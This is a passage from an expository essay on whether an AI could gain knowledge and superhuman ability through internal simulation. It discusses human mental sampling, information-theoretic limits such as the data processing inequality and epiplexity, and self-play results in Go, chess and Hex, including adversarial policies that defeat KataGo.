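In their model, people run one slightly inaccurate simulation after another, keep a tally of "yes" and "no" results, and stop when one leads the other by a certain number. If the ball is clearly going to miss, the first few simulations agree and the person can stop almost at once. When it is a close call, the tally goes back and forth and the person needs more simulations. The paper reports that people do more mental simulation when the outcome is more uncertain.

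The size of the required lead determines how careful the thinker is. If each simulation favors the likelier answer with probability *p*, and the thinker stops at a lead of *T*, the chance of settling on that answer is

*p*ᵀ / (*p*ᵀ + (1 − *p*)ᵀ)

When *p* is 70 percent, stopping at a lead of one gives the likelier answer 70 percent of the time. Waiting for a lead of three raises that to 93 percent and takes about six simulations on average. If simulations took no time or effort, a machine would have no reason to stop at a lead of three.

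Other evidence suggests that people often stop very early. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people heard that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and guessed its total baking time. The group's median guess was close to the best possible prediction, given how long cakes really take. But individual guesses varied as much as they would if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

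People think harder when more depends on the answer. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They used the participants' choices to estimate how many possibilities people seemed to be considering, and compared this with how much money a better strategy would earn. The correlation was 0.61, which is fairly strong given how much the studies differed in other ways.

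Experts also seem to look further ahead than beginners. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied people playing a four-in-a-row game. They fitted a search program to the players' moves and found that stronger players planned more deeply. This suggests that more simulation makes people better at the game, but experts also remembered the positions more accurately, so the extra depth may partly result from seeing the board better.

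### Why one simulation is often enough

Vul and colleagues also calculated how much people lose by stopping so soon, and their result is the best argument that more simulation would add little. In one of their examples, a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. Suppose that what she knows about the traffic implies a 70 percent chance that the bridge is faster. She doesn't know this number. She can only imagine how the traffic might be today, and the bridge is faster in 70 percent of the days she might imagine.

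If she imagines one day and takes whichever road is faster in it, she will choose the bridge 70 percent of the time and the tunnel 30 percent. The bridge is right with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3, so her chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent.

She could also imagine several days and go with the majority. If *p* is the chance that the bridge is faster and *q* is the chance that most of her imagined days favor the bridge, then her chance of being right is

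*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

With three imagined days, *q* is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 percent. The formula gives these results:

| Imagined days | Chance of choosing the bridge | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

Unlimited simulation is only 12 percentage points better than a single imagined day. For any choice between two options, the difference is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*), which is at most 12.5 points. The difference is small because when the options are about equally good, it hardly matters which she picks, and when one is almost certainly better, the first imagined day will probably show it.

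Vul and colleagues assume that the driver does not know in advance how difficult a choice will be, and they treat all values of *p* between 50 and 100 percent as equally likely. On average, the driver is right 50 percent of the time with a random guess, 67 percent with one simulation, 70 percent with three, and 75 percent with unlimited simulation, so the first simulation provides two-thirds of the possible improvement.

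The case for stopping early is even stronger once the time spent imagining is counted. Suppose each correct choice earns a dollar, mistakes cost nothing, and acting on a choice takes one second. Somebody who guesses at random for 100 seconds makes 100 choices and earns about 50 dollars. Somebody who spends a second imagining before each choice has time for just 50, and would earn only 50 dollars even if every choice were correct. If each mistake instead costs a dollar, running one simulation before each choice is best whenever fewer than ten simulations would fit into the time it takes to act.

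So people may be sensible to simulate as little as they do. But this conclusion depends on simulations taking time, and the AI in the simulation argument can run an unlimited number. Vul and colleagues write that if samples took no time, we should take infinitely many. Only the small gain from extra simulations supports the near-limit objection.

Whether 12 points is a small advantage depends on the purpose. It wouldn't matter much to somebody choosing a route to the airport. But in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, the superforecasters stood out with a lead equivalent to about eight points of probability. That lead is measured in probabilities and the 12 points in correct choices, but a machine with a steady 12-point advantage would do very well in a market or an election campaign. Against a person who took 25 samples before an important decision, its advantage would be about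 one point.

Even unlimited simulation cannot get the driver above 70 percent, because that ceiling comes from her model of the traffic. If an accident has just closed the bridge, she won't find out by imagining more days. Vul and colleagues add that if the model is somewhat wrong, even infinitely many samples will produce worse results than their calculation suggests. She would need a better model to raise the ceiling, for example one updated with a traffic report.

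### Where a few simulations are not enough

The calculation concerns a single choice between two options, with a fixed reward for being right. Vul and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on a few samples can miss rare disasters. Their example is Russian roulette, with a bullet in one of six chambers. A player who imagines three outcomes has a 58 percent chance of never imagining the bullet. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, even a thousand simulations would miss it 37 percent of the time. A machine with unlimited simulation would find every disaster that its model allows for.

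People may partly make up for this by thinking about extreme events more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that this habit, which psychologists usually regard as a bias, may be a rational way to use limited time. The habit would help the roulette player, but only with the kinds of danger that already come to mind.

Long plans are a bigger problem. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the better option at each step is right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the plan. The plan succeeds 37 percent of the time if each step is chosen using one simulation, 56 percent with three, and 60 percent with unlimited simulations. So the way small errors add up doesn't by itself make many simulations necessary.

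But the steps of a real plan usually depend on each other. A move that looks bad now may be the best one because of what it makes possible ten moves later, so the planner has to compare whole plans. With two options at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion plans. Vul and colleagues considered choices among up to 32 options and found that having more options made it worthwhile to take more samples, up to about 75 samples in the range of costs they tested. Their calculation also starts with a list of options, so it does not cover the work of thinking up a new one, such as putting wheels under a suitcase.

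Vul and colleagues assume that each sample, or simulation, is a fully worked-out possibility that comes up exactly as often as it should, given what the person knows. They say that producing one may take a lot of step-by-step reasoning, and that standard computer methods often need many rounds of calculation to do it. Someone who decides from one sample may therefore have thought for a long time. A machine with unlimited computing could produce proper samples from models far too complicated for a person to work through.

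Thought alone can also remove some uncertainty. Somebody who glances at the number 2,047 might give it a 70 percent chance of being prime. It is 23 times 89, and she could find this out by trying a few divisions, without learning anything new about the world. The driver's 70 percent instead reflected missing facts, and the calculation in *One and Done?* applies to that kind of uncertainty. A hard decision in business or medicine probably involves both kinds, and nobody has measured the proportions.

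Finally, a simulation's result can be useful more than once. Vul and colleagues mostly assume that people start afresh with each decision, but they note that general conclusions, such as a rule for sorting things into categories, can guide many later decisions. They expect people to think for longer in such cases because the result can be reused. A machine that trains on its own simulations takes this reuse much further. In the Hex experiments, doubling the simulations behind each move brought a modest gain, as we would expect from the near-limit objection, but training on the results of earlier simulations brought a far larger one.

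## Can thinking alone produce new knowledge about the world?

Most people don't know the trillionth digit of pi, but they could find it without observing anything. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a short program with enough computing time will produce it. Thinking is much less help in working out how many fingers a stranger is holding out behind his back. In an online debate about nanotechnology, a skeptic imagined giving 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers a billion years to think before making a single guess. They would do hardly better than a child who answered at once.

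A theorem called the *data processing inequality* makes this difference exact. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, written *H*. Suppose the stranger is equally likely to hold out any number of fingers from one to eight. Your uncertainty is then 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the number. If a friend standing behind him tells you that the number is even, four possibilities remain and your uncertainty falls to 2 bits, so the friend's report contained one bit of information about the fingers. In general, the information that data *D* contain about a fact *W* is the average reduction in uncertainty,

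*I*(*W*;*D*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W*|*D*)

where *H*(*W*|*D*) is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reasoner who has seen the data.

Now let *Z* be anything that a system computes from *D* while it receives nothing else from the world. The inequality is

*I*(*W*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*D*)

The proof is short. We can split the information that *D* and *Z* together contain about *W* in two ways:

*I*(*W*;*D*) + *I*(*W*;*Z*|*D*) = *I*(*W*;*Z*) + *I*(*W*;*D*|*Z*)

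*Z* depends on the world only through *D*, so a perfect reasoner who already has *D* learns nothing more about *W* from *Z*, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so *I*(*W*;*Z*) cannot be larger than *I*(*W*;*D*).

For a closed system, *D* is everything it contained when it closed, and *Z* is everything it thinks afterwards. A million simulated drug trials therefore contain no more information about a real liver than the library the drug researcher started with.

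But the inequality does not limit what a system can work out from its data. Suppose the friend says the number of fingers is the trillionth digit of pi. This clue contains all three bits, because a perfect reasoner would know the answer immediately, but anyone else would have to compute the digit.

| What the friend tells you | Uncertainty before you think | Uncertainty after unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|
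| Nothing | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The number is even | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The number is the trillionth digit of pi | 3 bits | 0 bits |

We can divide the error in any forecast in the same way. If *q* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, then

average of log₂(1/*q*) = *H*(*W*|*D*) + shortfall

The shortfall is the extra error from imperfect reasoning about the data. Thinking can reduce it, at best to zero, but only new data can reduce *H*(*W*|*D*).

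### What a limited reasoner gains by computing

Information theory usually assumes a perfect reasoner, who gains nothing by computing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show how this assumption can lead to strange results. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a learning method, both simple to describe, and no human games. It ended with megabytes of learned weights and superhuman play. Kolmogorov complexity, one standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Because a short program produced AlphaZero's weights, they contain very little information by this measure, which would suggest that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

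Finzi and colleagues think such measures fall short because they ignore how much computation is needed. A description of AlphaZero is very different from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialized chips, unless you can do the computation instantly. They propose a measure called *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", the amount of structure that a reasoner with limited computing power can learn from data.

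To see how it works, imagine sending somebody a set of data *X* in as few bits as possible. You first send a program *P* that predicts the data, and then the extra bits the recipient needs wherever the predictions fall short. The average total length is

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, *P*(*X*) is the probability it gives to the data, and E stands for the average. A longer program is worth sending only if it saves more bits than it costs. Now allow only programs that finish within a time limit *T*, and call the best of them *P*\*. The epiplexity of the data is the length of that program, |*P*\*|. The remaining bits, E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], are the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to a reasoner with that much time.

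A list of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict it. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Text, chess games and photographs contain both structure and randomness, in different proportions.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. They estimated epiplexity from how far and for how long each network's errors fell during training.

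The results depended heavily on the rule. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the network learned almost at once, so there was little structure to learn and little randomness left over. With rule 30, the final rows looked random and the network made no progress. With rule 54, the network kept improving slowly as it learned more structure. All three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computing to run.

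A limited reasoner can learn something new from simulation even when it already knows the rule being simulated. But the amount of simulation does not determine how much there is to learn; for example, a system could simulate the cellular automaton rule 30 forever and find no pattern it could use.

Another experiment suggests that much of what a mind with limited computing time learns may be shortcuts that a mind with unlimited time would not need. Networks that had to predict the final row of the cellular automaton rule 54 in one jump learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts, probably by recognizing shapes that travel along the row and collide. Networks that could work through the intermediate rows did worse at first. With enough computing power, they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step.

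Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, regardless of what that structure describes, so a network can learn a lot by mastering rule 54 without learning anything new about the liver.

Finzi and colleagues also question the common assumption that a model trained on human writing can learn only what the writers knew how to do. They cite AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a model that reads a murder mystery and has to predict the murderer's name. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, but the model has to reason from the clues to the name.

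To test a simple version of this, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table showing how likely each symbol was to follow another, and hid part of the table from the network. The network learned to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything. A system might likewise become better at interpreting our records than the people who wrote them, but how much that would help depends on how much the records contain.

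### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks that even a small amount of data contains far more information than people get out of it. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker. They transmit one bit per second for about a month and a half, a total of just over four million bits, and a similar message arrives every ten years. People work out that each message is a picture of another universe. The second picture shows that objects there move, and the third shows how their motion changes. By the fifth, the physicists' theory predicts the picture almost exactly. People eventually trick the senders and take over their world, which takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days in the other universe.

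Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess general relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

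He accepts that we can learn only so much from data. On average, one additional bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and it provides no information about anything unrelated to it. But he thinks people fall far short of this limit. His ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. No real machine could carry it out in full.

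The story illustrates how much a civilization might do with ten years to think about each picture. It cannot show that anyone could work out the physics of a universe from three pictures, because Yudkowsky invented both the pictures and the physicists' success.

The blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, examined the claim about the apple in 2023. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other with a force of *GmM*/*r*², where *m* and *M* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. According to titotal, each would move by about the width of a hydrogen atom in ten seconds if nothing else affected it. Titotal's essay understates the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass, by a factor of about ten. With the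 correct value, the apples would still move only about a billionth of a meter, far too little for a webcam to detect.

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, and the air may push them together a little every time. Repetition would not remove that error, as with the firefighter's harness. Henry Cavendish had to build equipment to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, with a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

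A video does show that apples fall with the same acceleration, but titotal points out that this has many possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies somewhere below the picture. (Einstein himself began with the fact that gravity feels the same as acceleration, so equal falling is a hint of general relativity. But only somebody who already had other reasons to look for such a theory would get far with it.)

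Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories is harder still. The strongest evidence came from a drift in Mercury's orbit, which differed from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from starlight that bent by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passed the sun. The essay also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and prompts them to consider how a superintelligence could deduce relativity from these. Both pictures are in fact computer-generated, and the software that made them contained neither theory of gravity.

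One of the commenters who defended Yudkowsky argued that Newton's theory seems simpler than Einstein's only because we learn it first, and that a mind as familiar with curved space as we are with flat space might find Einstein's equations at least as natural. titotal replied that Einstein already knew Maxwell's equations and special relativity, which make general relativity a natural next step, and that three frames of an apple provide neither. The commenter accepted this and said they were deliberately not defending the claim about three frames.

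Another commenter argued that a few images could easily contain enough information to pick out the right theory of physics, because general relativity or quantum theory might take less than a kilobyte to write down, whereas the images contain megabytes. But somebody objected that the AI would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, that the camera was on a planet, and that the planet had apples, all of which take far more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

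Megabytes may also be a misleading measure of how much can be learned from data. When Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small pictures, the pictures contained the most total information but the least learnable structure. More than 99 percent of the information in the pictures was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. The networks in that experiment were small, and a perfect reasoner might find more structure. Still, most of the bits in a webcam image probably have little to do with gravity.

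Yudkowsky's claim survives some of this criticism because he said only that the AI would consider general relativity. A mind that works through every short theory will eventually consider general relativity, whether or not it has seen an apple. As titotal acknowledges, the passage could mean only that. But if the claim is about what the AI could learn from the apple, the three frames would have to support general relativity over its rivals, and they would hardly do so.

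### A million years in a cave

Two commenters argued about a human version of this question in the discussion under Futerman's *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022), a talk about global catastrophes. One, a scientist, imagined an immortal man who sits in a cave and thinks for a million years, and asked whether he could come out with a blueprint for an atomic bomb that someone could build without changes.

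The scientist thought not, because a cave could exist in a vast number of possible worlds, and the man could not learn from it which one he lived in. He could not work out the periodic table, since he would have no access to most of the elements. He might emerge with a brilliant design for a machine and then learn that the materials for it do not exist.

The other commenter said that the man would succeed, stressing that a million years is a very long time, but had assumed that the man could use the internet. When the scientist asked again about a man who had only his memories of life as a hunter-gatherer, the commenter agreed that the man would fail.

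They agreed about the man without a library, however long he thought. The man with the internet is not a closed system, because he could write to laboratories and ask them to try things. The simulation argument is about a man between these two, who has a library but cannot send or receive letters.

His chances would depend a lot on the date of the library. If its newest book were from 1930, it would describe neither the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, nor nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938. He might speculate about both, along with many things that don't exist. A library from today would describe both discoveries and the first bombs, so he could learn much of what he needed by reading. Those later books would help him much more than extra years in the cave.

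More generally, the scientist argued that thought has limits because any long chain of reasoning about the world contains assumptions, unknown factors and calculations too large to do. For example, solving the exact equations of quantum mechanics for a crystal would take more computer time than the universe can provide, so researchers use approximations and compare the results with experiments. Unlimited simulation would remove this limit on computation, but the man would still need to know exactly what was in the crystal.

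### How much is left in the records

Both sides accept that logic limits what thought can do. Yudkowsky says so himself, and the commenters agreed about the man without a library. But the same logic can't show that thinking adds nothing, because thinking clearly helps with pi. The two sides disagree about how much remains to be worked out from existing data, and no theorem can tell us that. In Go, a lot remained, because the rules determine the value of every move and the best players were still far from perfect. With the stranger's fingers, almost nothing does. Medicine and engineering are somewhere in between, and people's guesses differ enormously.

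General relativity supports the view that thinking alone can produce a lot of new knowledge about the world. Astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit since 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915 without any new observation of Mercury. The records had contained evidence for a better theory of gravity for more than fifty years before anyone thought of the theory. A closed system with the physics and astronomy of 1905 might have found the theory and checked it against Mercury. It could also have predicted how much starlight bends near the sun, but it could not have confirmed the prediction, because that required photographs of an eclipse, which astronomers took in 1919.

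Guesses vary widely in the debate about nanotechnology, which is where the question about fingers comes from. One participant asked whether 10,000 of the smartest people, with perfect memories, a billion years and a large but limited amount of computer time, could design working molecular machines without doing any useful experiments. The participant put the group's chances at about 40 percent, and thought that a similar group with the books of 1900 and a huge amount of video of the world at that time could probably reinvent almost everything people have invented since.

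The skeptic, who runs a company trying to build such machines, thought the group would certainly fail. The skeptic objected that we can easily imagine working out airplanes and rockets in advance because we already know they are possible, which we learned only when somebody built them. The objection also weakens the example of relativity, since we remember the theories that turned out right and forget many that looked equally good on paper.

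The skeptic also pointed out that the records contain errors. The group could test a theory of chemical reactions against published experiments, but some of those results would not replicate, and without a laboratory the group could not repeat the experiments to find out which. Careful thought would expose some bad results, because they would conflict with many good ones. But if a faulty experiment is the only one on its subject, and its numbers look plausible, the group could study it for a billion years and still believe it.

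## What has self-play achieved in games?

Board games are the most favorable setting for improvement through simulation, because the simulations are exact, the results are certain, and practice requires only computing. In *self-play*, a program practices by playing against itself. If this could not make a program better than people at chess or Go, we would have little reason to expect internal simulation to produce superhuman ability anywhere else.

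### From the rules to superhuman play

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. The researchers gave it the rules, a way to score finished games, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. Its network started with random weights and improved through the loop of search and training.

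AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations before each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the second run amounted to more than 150 lifetimes of practice.

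The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to human knowledge no longer limiting what it could learn.

The same method worked in other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. These times understate the computation involved, since 5,000 specialized chips were generating the games.

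*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a single design could be both general and strong. But AlphaZero's developers trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that mastered chess could not play shogi.

### What the ratings mean

Researchers compare players with the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's can expect to score, on average,

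1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The ratings for Go programs in the table come from Silver and colleagues' tournament, in which each program had five seconds per move. The human figure comes from *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
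| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| Best human players | no higher than 3,900 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone plays whichever move it rates highest, without looking ahead. Its rating is 2,130 points below that of the full program, so the rating formula predicts it would win about one game in 200,000 against that program. After 40 days of self-play, the network alone was very good at Go but not superhuman. The program surpassed people only when it also simulated the consequences of its moves during the game. Self-play and looking ahead are both internal simulation, so the result still favors the simulation argument, but it suggests that a system may need to keep simulating after it has trained.

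The formula also implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Nobody has checked this. People would lose nearly every game, so researchers have to rate the strongest programs against each other. The Elo system assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C, which is not always true.

Draws can hide differences in strength. AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. That score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Against Elmo in shogi, it lost eight games but won 90, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. Many experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw, so even a perfect player might not often beat a good one.

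### How much more simulation adds

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much self-play training improved play in Hex. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and had them play each other. Once they played better than chance, the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A network with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three.

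Jones points out that a very simple contest gives the same result. One player draws *n* random numbers, the other draws 2*n*, and the player with the highest number wins. The highest is equally likely to be any of the 3*n* numbers, so the player who draws more wins two-thirds of the time. Skill at Hex might therefore amount to having a larger pool of strategies to choose from, though Jones acknowledges that the match could be a coincidence.

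Jones also found that a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. If ten times the training adds 500 points, so does fifteen times the search, and each doubling of search adds very roughly 130 points. In Anthony and colleagues' experiment with Hex, doubling a search that had no network added only about 42 points. A trained network probably makes extra search more useful, but the comparison is loose because their search was already running 10,000 simulations per move. Jones's searches examined at most 512 positions, so returns may not have diminished as much.

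In chess, which positions a program examines matters more than how many. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, yet its rating rose faster when Silver and colleagues gave both programs more time per move. AlphaZero's network directed the search toward promising moves, so each additional position improved its play more.

Jones's curves flatten only at perfect play. Until then, improvement was smooth, and the gain from each tenfold increase in computing did not shrink. On the 9 × 9 board, a program could reach perfect play in under three hours on one graphics card. Each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the computing required by about seven. Each further gain of 500 points also took more computing than the last, but this would not limit a system with unlimited simulation.

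No one knows what perfect play looks like in full-sized Go, so the curves there are harder to interpret. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in training, and suggests that their networks may have been too small. If the pattern it reports in the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago also holds for Go, networks up to a hundred times larger would have become stronger in the same training time. The slowdown may reflect the capacity of the network rather than the limits of the game. AlphaGo Zero still passed human level, finishing nearly 1,300 rating points above the best humans.

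### New ideas or better calculation?

Someone could accept all of this and still think human imagination is near its limit, because the programs may have won only by calculating more accurately than people, without using any ideas that people lacked.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that human professionals use, and later it chose previously unknown variations over them. After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports.

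A better test is whether people can learn the ideas and use them without the machine's computing power. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero and chess. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that went with particular plans, and kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then found positions that illustrated each pattern and gave them to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2,700 and 2,800.

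Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in 12 or 16 positions. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved it farther forward, inviting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around the enemy king. In one of the lines that followed, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Players already knew the trick of provoking a pawn, but Schut and colleagues thought the queen sacrifice,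 which brought no immediate attack, might be new. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever after seeing the explanation.

The experiment was small and had no comparison group. The later positions may have been easier, and the fourth grandmaster got only one more answer right out of sixteen. "Correct" meant only that the player had chosen AlphaZero's move. Still, some of the best players in the world had missed these ideas and could apply several of them after seeing a few examples. This fits Deutsch's view that people can understand anything, but it counts against the view that people had already thought of everything useful.

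Jeffrey Heninger, in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, disagrees about where such moves come from. He thinks a chess program finds them by searching through many sequences of moves, and that this is recombination rather than the invention of a new strategy. He admits that this may be impossible to test, because calculation and strategic judgment are hard to separate. The distinction matters little for the simulation argument, since an idea found by search is as useful as one that comes from inspiration. His stronger point is that chess has few enough sensible moves for search to work. He doubts that search would work for something like the invention of language, which has far more possibilities.

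### What Go players learned

*Computers and chess masters* summarizes research by Choi and colleagues on human Go players. They found that the quality of players' moves had stayed about the same until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods appeared. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off in less than two years, at a gain of two percentage points. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

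Shin and colleagues used Korean military service to check whether the programs had caused the improvement. Go players serving in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. In a second study, they found that human players tried more new moves after the programs appeared, and that greater novelty was associated with better moves.

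The improvement shows that a long plateau can result from a shortage of ideas. The missing ideas were available to anyone who knew the rules of Go, but nobody had found them by thinking, despite thousands of years of study. Before 2017, a supporter of the near-limit objection could have wrongly concluded from the flat record that people had got nearly all they could out of the game.

People may have improved partly by imitating the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program, and a player can memorize a good opening without understanding it. People also remained far weaker than the programs, so much of the programs' lead must come from calculation or from knowledge that people have not absorbed.

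*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that games remain a rare example of people adopting strategies that machines discovered. It adds that some changes in Go openings look less alien when compared with the game's long history.

### The positions that self-play missed

Superhuman Go programs can lose to opponents that amateurs would beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, a very strong public program trained by self-play. The researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97 percent of its games when KataGo ran about 4,000 simulations per move, which the researchers estimate is enough to play much better than any human.

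In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 percent, and the estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of these games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to any normal opponent.

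Extra search helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. Only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the right move, and no computer could complete one.

KataGo's developer suggested an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A simple way of counting the empty points around a group is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and rings are so rare in self-play that training hardly ever penalized the mistake. This is the coverage problem that Schaul describes. KataGo had exact rules and perfect feedback, but its practice games included too few of the positions it evaluated incorrectly.

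More self-play might never have fixed this weakness in KataGo's play, but a different kind of simulation exposed it. The attacker learned without human games or advice by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. A closed system could in principle train attackers against itself in the same way and then learn from its defeats.

### Attempts at repair

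KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings, and the original attack soon stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and two other kinds of repaired program. One had gone through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The other used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's original design was to blame.

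| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new trick that got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which it could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since the new type of network had the same weakness. Playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

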